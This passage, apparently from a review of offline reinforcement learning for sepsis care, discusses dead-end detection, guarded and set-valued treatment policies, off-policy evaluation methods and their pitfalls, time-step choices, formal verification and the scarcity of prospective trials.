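DistDeD, the distributional version of dead-end detection, already includes the CQL penalty. The penalty improved the ranking of patients even without the other changes, so it did more than produce extra alarms. However, *Risk Sensitive Dead-end Identification in Safety-Critical Offline Reinforcement Learning* reports that a heavier penalty moves the estimates further from the true values, and that more conservative estimates catch more of the patients who die but also raise more false alarms.

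This may be a good trade-off if a flag only brings a doctor to the bedside. It is a worse one if the flag identifies treatments to avoid, because the penalty will tend to produce warnings against rare treatments that help. The hybrid would give up part of the freedom that Fatemi and colleagues wanted to preserve.

A system could also apply the two approaches one after the other. It would first list the treatments with enough records to judge, then remove any with a dead-end flag, and leave the decision to clinicians if nothing remained. With a minimum of 100 records, the list in the example above would start with both treatments and end with only the alternative. The system would avoid guessing about rare treatments, but it would still miss a rare treatment that works, and confounding could still lead it to remove the wrong treatment. Neither dead-end study tested such a combination.

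### Limiting where a policy may lead

A course of treatment can be unusual even when each step in it is common. A litre of fluid in four hours might be common at every stage of a stay, but a patient who received a litre at each of 18 steps would receive 18 litres in total, perhaps more than anyone in the records. The system would then be relying on forecasts for a condition that does not appear in those records.

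Yan, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies*, address this by restricting the patient states that a policy may lead to, as well as the treatments. They call the mechanism a guardian, and it works in three steps:

1. Estimate how densely the records cover each combination of 13 patient features and the doses of fluids and vasopressors.
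2. Set a cut-off that leaves a small share of the recorded decisions outside, and treat every less dense combination as unfamiliar.
3. Train the policy on simulated patients, with a limit on how often it may lead them into unfamiliar combinations.

The simulator predicts a patient's next state from similar past cases. Separate safety limits discourage the policy from letting blood oxygen saturation fall below 92 percent or urine output below 0.5 mL per kilogram per hour. These limits come from medical knowledge, so they can discourage a treatment even if clinicians often used it.

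Yan and colleagues presented the method at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, in December 2025. They had tested it on 18,923 intensive-care stays from MIMIC-III:

| | Agreement with clinicians | Estimated mortality |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | | 6.3% |
| CQL | 78.9% | 4.9% |
| CQL with the guardian | 90.9% | 5.5% |
| Simulator-trained policy with safety limits only | Almost none | Not available |
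| Simulator-trained policy with safety limits and the guardian | 54.9% | 1.4% |

The guardian made the biggest difference to the policies trained in the simulator. Without it, these policies chose doses that clinicians almost never gave, and their simulated patients became so unstable that Yan and colleagues could not estimate mortality. With the guardian and the safety limits, estimated mortality was 78 percent lower than under clinicians. Low oxygen readings fell by about half and low urine readings by about a fifth.

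These results come from simulated patients. Yan and colleagues used the same type of simulator to train the policy and to estimate its mortality, and they fitted the evaluation version to the complete dataset. If the simulator exaggerates the benefit of a dose, the policy will learn to use that dose and the evaluation will underestimate the resulting mortality. The guardian keeps the policy near recorded cases, where the simulator should make fewer mistakes, but it cannot correct for unrecorded reasons for clinicians' dose choices.

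Adding the guardian to CQL raised agreement with clinicians by 12 percentage points, but estimated mortality also rose, from 4.9 to 5.5 percent. The same happened with a variant of CQL, whose estimated mortality rose from 4.8 to 5.2 percent. Both rises are only slightly larger than the standard deviation across runs without the guardian, so they are weak evidence of harm, but they don't support Yan and colleagues' claim that adding the guardian reduced mortality estimates further.

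The theoretical guarantee is also limited. It means only that a policy will probably stay within familiar combinations for a set number of steps, not that patients will survive. It also applies to a different way of drawing the boundary than the experiments used. The preprint's formula implies that 13 records could be enough for 95 percent confidence with a one-point safety margin, which is hard to believe for a region with 15 dimensions. Standard bounds of this kind square the margin instead of the number of records, and would require about 15,000 records.

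The larger problem is that familiar states can still be dangerous. Many patients in intensive care die, so the records may densely cover the states that usually lead to death, and a guardian based on density would allow them. The limits on oxygen and urine output cover some of this danger, but they leave out much else that can kill a patient with sepsis. A dead-end value could in principle serve as an additional limit, and the guardian would keep the policy where there is some evidence for that value. Yan and colleagues did not try this, and they acknowledge that their method may prevent the discovery of treatments beyond current practice.

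### Leaving the choice to clinicians

All the recommending systems described so far must pick one treatment, even when the evidence barely separates two. *Clinician-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (Tang, Modi and colleagues, 2020) proposes a set-valued policy, which lists every treatment that is nearly as good as the best. Clinicians and patients can then choose among them based on things a survival score leaves out, such as side effects or the patient's wishes.

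The list has to remain safe whichever option clinicians choose. Tang and colleagues therefore define its value by the worst option on it, and require

V(s) ≥ (1 − ζ) · V*(s)

Here V*(s) is the value of the best possible treatment from state s onwards, V(s) is the value if clinicians pick the worst listed option at every step, and ζ is the loss the designers will accept.

If a system listed every treatment within 5 percent of the best one and assumed perfect decisions afterwards, small losses could compound. Over 18 steps, choosing the worst listed treatment each time could reduce the value to 0.95¹⁸, or about 40 percent, of the best. Tang and colleagues avoid this by assuming the worst listed choice at every later step when they decide what to list now. They prove that this works if a patient can never return to an earlier state and no reward is negative. Their sepsis task meets neither condition,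 so the support for the method there is empirical.

For treatments A and B, the list depends on how the designers score survival. If survival is worth 1 and death 0, a 5 percent margin admits any treatment with a survival rate of at least 77.9 percent, so clinicians see both. On the scale of +100 and −100 that Tang and colleagues use, A is worth 60 and B is worth 64. The cutoff is then 60.8, so clinicians see only B.

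Treatment C, which all four of its patients survived, is on neither list because Tang and colleagues exclude treatments with fewer than five records in a state. This rule gives little protection against chance results. If a fifth patient had received C and survived, C would look perfect and would be the only treatment on the list. Yet if a treatment's true survival rate is 80 percent, all five patients will survive about a third of the time. A set-valued policy therefore still needs a pessimistic estimate of each treatment's value.

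Tang and colleagues tested the method on 20,940 sepsis patients from MIMIC-III. With ζ at 0.05, half of the states had more than one listed treatment. The estimated value of the set-valued policy was about 8 percent below that of the single best policy by one evaluation method and 3 percent below by another. Both estimates were above the value clinicians achieved.

Sicker patients had fewer options on average. Tang and colleagues suggest this is because the choice of treatment matters less when a patient is stable, but the formula also contributes. For a patient with a 95 percent chance of survival under the best treatment, the value is 90 and the 5 percent margin allows a loss of 2.25 percentage points of survival. For a patient with a 60 percent chance, the value is 20 and the margin allows only half a point. When the chance is below 50 percent, the value is negative and the algorithm falls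 back on recommending only the treatment with the highest value. Tang and colleagues chose a proportional margin because a loss that a healthy patient can tolerate may be devastating for a sick one. But this gives clinicians the least choice for the sickest patients, for whom an error in the estimates could do the most damage.

Very high doses of both fluids and vasopressors also sometimes appeared in the lists as nearly equivalent to giving neither. Tang and colleagues think these patients may have been so ill that both choices led to similar outcomes. If so, some of them may have been in or near a dead-end, where all treatments have the same value. Options can be nearly equal because all of them are good or because all of them are hopeless, so clinicians would need to see the estimated risk of death beside the list.

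Listing both A and B would at least continue to produce records of patients given B, unlike a policy that always chose A. Those records could still be confounded, because clinicians would have reasons for giving B to some patients and not others. A randomised comparison would remove that problem, and it is easiest to justify when the options look nearly equal. It would need about 6,000 patients on each treatment to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between true rates of 80 and 82 percent.

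## How can a treatment policy be checked before it reaches patients?

A randomised trial gives the most reliable answer, but it is slow and exposes patients to a policy that may be worse than ordinary care. Researchers therefore start with off-policy evaluation, which uses old records to estimate how patients would have fared under the new policy. The estimate comes either from patients whose treatment happened to match the policy, or from a model that predicts how patients would have responded to other treatments.

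### Reweighting past patients

The simplest approach is to keep only the patients who received exactly what the policy would have advised, but few patients remain when histories are long. If a policy agrees with clinicians 70 percent of the time, and each agreement is independent of the others, the chance that it matches all of a ten-step history is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3 percent. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Missingness-Aware Policies in MDPs* (2026) uses 13,943 sepsis patients from MIMIC-III with at least ten four-hour steps. Only about 390 of them would match such a policy for ten steps. In practice agreement isn't independent, and the patients who match may be unusual, like the healthy ones who matched the no-drug policy in the AI Clinician dispute.

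Weighted importance sampling corrects for this by counting some patients more than others. Each patient gets a weight w, found by multiplying one ratio per decision:

w = [π(a₁|s₁) / b(a₁|s₁)] × [π(a₂|s₂) / b(a₂|s₂)] × …

Here π is the probability that the new policy would give the recorded treatment, and b is the probability that clinicians would. The policy's estimated value is the weighted average of each patient's total reward G, Σ wG / Σ w.

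Suppose 1,000 similar patients each faced a single treatment decision. Clinicians gave treatment A to 800 of them, of whom 80 percent survived, and treatment B to 200, of whom 82 percent survived. To evaluate a policy that gives each treatment half the time, we count each patient on A as 0.5/0.8, or 0.625, patients and each patient on B as 0.5/0.2, or 2.5. The weighted survival rate is 81 percent.

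Uneven weights make the estimate less precise, because a few patients can dominate it. The effective sample size measures this loss:

ESS = (Σ w)² / Σ w²

It is roughly the number of equally weighted patients that would give an equally precise answer. The last column of the table assumes that each of the 1,000 patients faced ten independent decisions of this kind.

| Policy | Weight on A | Weight on B | ESS, one decision | ESS, ten decisions |
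|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as clinicians | 1 | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Always A | 1.25 | 0 | 800 | 107 |
| Half A, half B | 0.625 | 2.5 | 640 | 12 |
| Always B | 0 | 5 | 200 | No matching patients |

A patient who received B ten times in a row would have a weight of nearly 10 million under the last policy, but with these numbers there is almost certainly no such patient.

Published policies have also had small effective sample sizes. Pei and colleagues report an effective sample size of 1.9 for their sepsis policy on 500 test patients, with one patient carrying two-thirds of the total weight. They cite an earlier intensive-care study with an effective sample size of 3.33 from 2,531 admissions. The effective sample size can be small even with a large database. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (2026), a study of drugs to prevent blood clots after stroke, evaluated a Conservative Q-learning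 (CQL) policy on 44,894 patients and got an effective sample size of 93.6, or 0.21 percent of the patients. A common rule of thumb is at least 10 percent.

Reweighting also assumes that clinicians sometimes gave each treatment the policy might choose, that the analyst knows how often they gave it, and that no hidden factor affected both treatment and survival. If clinicians chose a treatment 20 percent of the time but the analyst's model estimates 10 percent, the ratio for that decision is twice what it should be. Ten such errors make a patient's weight 1,024 times too large.

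### Predicting the outcomes instead

Fitted Q evaluation avoids weights. It learns Q-values for the policy under test from the condition

Q(s, a) = E[ r + γ · Σ π(a′|s′) Q(s′, a′) ]

Fitted Q evaluation uses the Q-learning equation, but instead of taking the maximum over later treatments, it averages over the treatments that the policy would choose. It then estimates the policy's value by averaging the values of patients' first states. Every patient contributes to the estimate, whatever treatment they received.

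However, fitted Q evaluation requires the analyst to trust the model. In the earlier example, all four patients who received treatment C survived. For a policy that gives everyone C, a simple fitted Q model and reweighting both estimate 100 percent survival. Reweighting also gives an effective sample size of four, which shows how little evidence there is, but fitted Q evaluation has no such built-in warning.

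Doubly robust estimation corrects the model's prediction using reweighted patient outcomes. Suppose a model predicts 90 percent survival on B, but 82 percent of the 200 patients who received it survived. For a policy that always gives B, the model's prediction is 0.90, and the recorded outcomes are 0.08 lower on average. Each of the 200 patients has a weight of 5, so the correction over all 1,000 patients is 200 × 5 × (−0.08) / 1,000 = −0.08, which lowers the estimate to 0.82. For a series of decisions, the method repeats this correction at each step.

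The name means that the estimate is right on average if either the outcome model or the model of clinicians' choices is right. This guarantee fails when both models are wrong or when a confounder is missing from the records. The correction also depends on the weights, so it can make the estimate worse when one or two patients have most of the weight. This is probably why one version of Pei and colleagues' policy had an estimated value above the highest possible value.

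Comparing the two kinds of estimate can at least reveal problems. In the stroke study, they differed by 0.055, more than the 0.02 the researchers had allowed. After the researchers adjusted the reward for confounding, the difference fell to 0.007. But close agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because both methods learn from the same patients' data and can make the same mistake.

Evaluation methods are hard to test on real records because nobody knows the true value of a new policy. For example, *Off-Policy Evaluation for Missingness-Aware Policies in MDPs* compares methods on the MIMIC-III patients using another estimate as the reference, fitted Q evaluation with complete reward data.

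### Easier to check, but not better

All these methods work best on policies that resemble clinicians' practice. *From Black Box to Bedside* describes a sepsis system whose agreement with clinicians rose from 23.1 to 90.6 percent when its developers added a penalty for departing from recorded treatments. If agreement at each step were independent of the other steps, the share of ten-step histories that match the policy throughout would rise from less than one in two million to about 37 percent. The developers report that the penalty did not reduce the policy's estimated value.

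That makes the second policy much easier to check, but not necessarily better for patients. A policy that copied clinicians' behaviour perfectly would have the highest possible effective sample size without saving any more lives than clinicians already do.

Pessimistic methods are therefore easier to evaluate, whether or not they lead to better treatment. If researchers discard every policy they cannot evaluate, the rest will tend to be conservative, and they will lose a better but more unusual policy along with the dangerous ones.

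Even a policy that imitates clinicians can be hard to evaluate. Pei and colleagues' imitation model had an effective sample size of only 2.1, probably because its probabilities differed from those of the separate model they used for clinicians' choices. Small differences multiply across steps. If the ratio of the two models' probabilities is 1.2 at each of ten steps for one patient and 0.8 for another, their final weights are about 6.2 and 0.11.

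### Choosing the luckiest estimate

Researchers usually train many versions of a policy and keep the one with the highest estimated value. Sun and Tang (2025), in *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, show why this is dangerous. They scored survival as 100 and death as 0, so a policy's value is its estimated survival percentage. The policies with the smallest effective sample sizes scored close to 100, and scores fell as the effective sample size rose.

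We would expect this even if all the policies were equally good. About 94 percent of the patients survived, so if an estimate depends on five of them, there is a 74 percent chance that all five lived and the policy gets a perfect score. Picking the highest score therefore favors policies evaluated on few patients, much as Q-learning favors treatments that a few patients happened to do well on. Sun and Tang considered only policies with a minimum effective sample size, but they set the minimum by hand and acknowledge that this could bias the results.

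A minimum effective sample size is also an imperfect safeguard. Dutta, Liu and Tang, in *Clarifying Uncertainty Quantification in Off-Policy Evaluation*, argue that researchers read too much into the effective sample size, and that a useful measure of uncertainty must reflect the estimate's actual error. The formula uses only the weights, not the outcomes. It also describes a reweighted estimate, so it cannot show how accurate a fitted Q estimate is. In one of Sun and Tang's results, an effective sample size of 162 would suggest a margin of error of about 3.4 percentage points, but their resampling of patients gave a margin of about 2.1 points.

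The choice of evaluation method can change which policy scores highest. Luo, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, ran more than 17,000 evaluations on sepsis patients from MIMIC-III and found that the performance of learned policies varied significantly with the evaluation method, the reward and other details of the set-up. In some cases a policy that chose treatments at random scored higher than the learned ones. Luo and colleagues point out that published sepsis studies have used different estimators and rewards, and that many omit simple comparisons such as random treatment or imitation. Results from different papers are therefore hard to compare.

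A policy that chooses treatments at random can score well when the estimate depends on very few patients. On Pei and colleagues' test patients, a random policy had an effective sample size of 1.0. Because 85 percent of those patients survived, an estimate that depends on one of them will usually be excellent. Luo and colleagues do not reject reinforcement learning in medicine, but they ask for common standards and for every study to include the simple comparisons. Both requests seem modest given their results.

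### How long should a time step be?

Nearly all the sepsis studies divide a stay into four-hour steps, a convention that the AI Clinician popularised. Sun and Tang tested whether step length matters by training policies with steps of one, two, four and eight hours on 18,377 stays from MIMIC-III. They used batch-constrained Q-learning, which excludes treatments that clinicians rarely gave. The table shows scores for their more stable type of policy, tested at the step length used in training. Clinicians scored 94.1.

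| Step length | Reweighted estimate (95% interval) | Effective sample size | Fitted Q estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 95.8 (93.5 to 97.9) | 48 | 94.4 |
| 2 hours | 95.2 (92.6 to 97.1) | 81 | 95.4 |
| 4 hours | 94.9 (92.5 to 96.7) | 162 | 95.3 |
| 8 hours | 94.1 (92.0 to 95.7) | 306 | 96.7 |

Reweighting ranks the one-hour policy first and the eight-hour policy last, while fitted Q evaluation reverses that order. The intervals around the reweighted estimates all include the clinicians' score, so none of these estimates shows a clear improvement over the clinicians.

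For a fairer comparison, Sun and Tang also converted the treatments to test all four policies on the same data. On four-hour data the policies were nearly indistinguishable. Their fitted Q estimates were identical, which Sun and Tang take as a sign that the policies behaved similarly after conversion. On one-hour data the two-hour policy scored about three points higher than the eight-hour one by both methods. Sun and Tang conclude that steps of one or two hours work best overall. The evidence for that is thin, since only one of the 16 combinations of policy and test data had an interval entirely above the clinicians' score, and only by 0.03 points.

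Records alone could not show which policies would work better. Frost, Vaidya and Harris (2026), in *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, answered a similar question in a simulator, where they could run each policy and see the result. They first examined how fixed time steps affect real records, using 12,238 intensive-care patients on insulin infusions in MIMIC-IV. Clinicians who raised the insulin rate after a high glucose reading typically did so within 14 minutes. Two events 14 minutes apart fall in the same one-hour step about 77 percent of the time and in the same four-hour step about 94 percent of the time.

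The usual safeguard pairs each treatment with measurements from the step before it. A high glucose reading that prompted extra insulin then appears to come after the insulin, as though the insulin had raised the patient's glucose. Frost and colleagues found this reversal in more than 70 percent of such pairs. A drug that doctors give in response to a crisis can therefore look like its cause, even when the original record has the events in the right order, and the same could happen with vasopressors.

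Frost and colleagues' simulated trial used 30 virtual patients with type 1 diabetes. A competent but imperfect policy controlled their insulin, making decisions at irregular intervals of 10 minutes to 2 hours. The researchers trained three methods on its records: plain imitation, implicit Q-learning (IQL) and CQL. They trained each method on the original records and on versions with regular time steps, then tested the resulting policies on virtual patients with irregular decision times.

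With the original timing, IQL and CQL did substantially better than the policy that produced the data. With four-hour steps, all three methods did worse than that policy, and up to 60 percent worse than they did with the original timing. Two-hour steps reduced performance less, but no method trained on them beat that policy.

The retrospective check did not reveal the damage. When Frost and colleagues applied fitted Q evaluation to records with two-hour or four-hour steps, it predicted returns 1.5 to 3 times as high as the policies achieved. Its predictions were reasonably accurate on the original records. Learning and evaluation had both used the same distorted records, so they overestimated the same treatments.

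This is the most direct evidence that a bad policy can pass a standard retrospective check, though it comes from a simulator. Frost and colleagues acknowledge that the virtual patients are simpler than real ones and that the intervals between decisions were random, whereas doctors act sooner when a patient gets worse. The simulator also had no hidden confounding, so conditions were favourable for fitted Q evaluation when it gave accurate estimates on the original records.

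Longer time steps raised the effective sample size from 48 to 306 in Sun and Tang's study, because a policy that makes fewer decisions has fewer chances to differ from clinicians. But Frost and colleagues' results suggest that this simplification can make the policy worse. Of the 50 healthcare studies from 2016 to 2026 that they reviewed, 43 had forced their data into regular time steps.

### Proving what a policy will do in a model

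Some checks examine a policy's behaviour instead of estimating its value from patient records. One is formal verification, in which software calculates the exact probability of an event in a mathematical model of the patient. *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (Gross, 2026) applied this to a model with 716 patient states and the usual 25 treatments, based on about 17,000 sepsis patients in MIMIC-III.

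An example in Gross's paper has one patient and two treatments. The first treatment leads to survival with 30 percent probability and otherwise to a second state, where the chance of survival is 80 percent. The other treatment leads to that second state with 40 percent probability and otherwise to death. The highest chance of survival is therefore 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.8, or 86 percent, and the lowest is 0.4 × 0.8, or 32 percent. The software does the same calculation over all 716 states.

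In the full model, the best possible policy has a survival rate of 87.5 percent and the worst has 63.3 percent. Even under the policy that best avoids severe organ failure, 44 percent of patients experience it. Starting the calculation from one patient's state would give that patient's highest possible chance of survival, which is one minus the risk that Dead-end Discovery is meant to estimate. Formal verification could therefore find every dead-end in the model exactly, although a dead-end in the model may not be one for a real patient.

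Gross then trained a neural network to follow the best policy, and its survival rate in the model matched the optimum, so the usual evaluation would have found nothing wrong. But when Gross removed the network's inputs one at a time, survival fell most when the missing input was the amount of fluid the patient had received in the previous four hours. In a second test, this input was the most important in 93.4 percent of states. The network may have learned to continue or adjust the last dose largely regardless of the patient's condition. That could fail in a hospital where past doses and illness are related differently.

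A less worrying explanation is that the network was trained on only 716 distinct patients, one for each state, and may simply have used the previous dose to tell them apart. Either way, a survival figure would not have revealed the problem. Luo and colleagues removed the previous dose from their own data because they considered it part of the treatment.

The word "exact" applies only to the model, which inherits any confounding in the records used to build it. Gross warns that the benchmark should not guide medical practice.

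### Looking for specific dangers

A hazard test starts from a list of situations in which certain decisions would be unacceptable, and counts how often the policy makes those decisions. Gross cites work by Jia and colleagues that applied this kind of safety engineering to sepsis policies to find and reduce unsafe behaviour before use. Formal verification can also help, for example by calculating how likely a policy is to withhold vasopressors from a patient with low blood pressure.

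Tests that count how often a policy breaks listed safety rules don't need an estimate of survival, so they are useful when the effective sample size is as small as two. They find only the dangers on the list, so a policy can pass by being cautious in the listed situations even if it is poor everywhere else. The count is more informative when compared with how often clinicians break the same rules, since they sometimes have good reasons to.

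Researchers can also change part of a patient's record and see whether the policy's advice changes sensibly. *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management* (2026) reports audits of this kind. One system, MedDT, relied on correlations with past treatments, a weakness similar to the one Gross found. On one audit, its sensitivity score was 0.10, compared with 0.01 for a system designed to follow the patient's physiology. A low score is good only if the altered detail should not have mattered, since a policy that ignored its inputs would score zero.

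Clinicians can judge whether advice makes medical sense, and they may notice dangers that nobody thought to list. Sun and Tang say their policies may be of limited clinical use because they chose a noticeably different mix of doses than clinicians did. A fair review would show doctors the patient's condition and two treatments without revealing which one came from the policy, though it would still measure only medical opinion.

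Testing at another hospital could reveal whether a policy has learned one hospital's habits. The toxic-mimicry study describes its test on MIMIC-IV as external validation, but those records come from the same Boston hospital as MIMIC-III. A real test would evaluate the unchanged policy on records from a hospital where doctors have different habits. Those records may also include enough patients to judge a treatment that is rare in Boston but common at the second hospital. They would still not show why some patients received the treatment and others did not.

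### Has anyone tried these systems on patients?

Very few offline reinforcement learning systems have reached a prospective trial, in which researchers follow patients after the system starts making recommendations. Of the 50 studies that Frost and colleagues reviewed, 45 relied entirely on old records, two used simulators, and three included a prospective trial in people. Those three covered blood glucose in type 2 diabetes, brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease, and incontinence after prostate surgery. The diabetes study was described as a proof of concept and the incontinence study as a pilot, so neither was meant to settle whether such a system improves long-term health.

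None of the three tested a dead-end detector or a policy for sepsis. As of late 2026, there appear to be no published prospective results for either kind of system in intensive care, though a review of published papers can miss trials that are still running.

A dead-end detector could begin with a silent trial, in which it scores patients in real time but doctors don't see the scores, so its flags can't influence treatment. Researchers could count every false alarm as it happened. The trial would show how well the detector predicts death, but not whether avoiding a flagged treatment helps.

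Answering that last question requires a trial that randomly assigns who gets the advice, and the trial's size depends heavily on which patients it includes. A trial would need about 35,000 patients in each group to have an 80 percent chance of confirming the loop-diuretic policy's estimated reduction in mortality of half a percentage point. About 1,800 in each group would be enough if the trial enrolled only patients in the two states where the policy disagreed with most clinicians, and if the larger reduction estimated for them is real. A policy that departs from usual care in only a few well-documented situations is therefore easier to test in a trial, as well as on old records, provided researchers enrol the patients whose treatment it would change.
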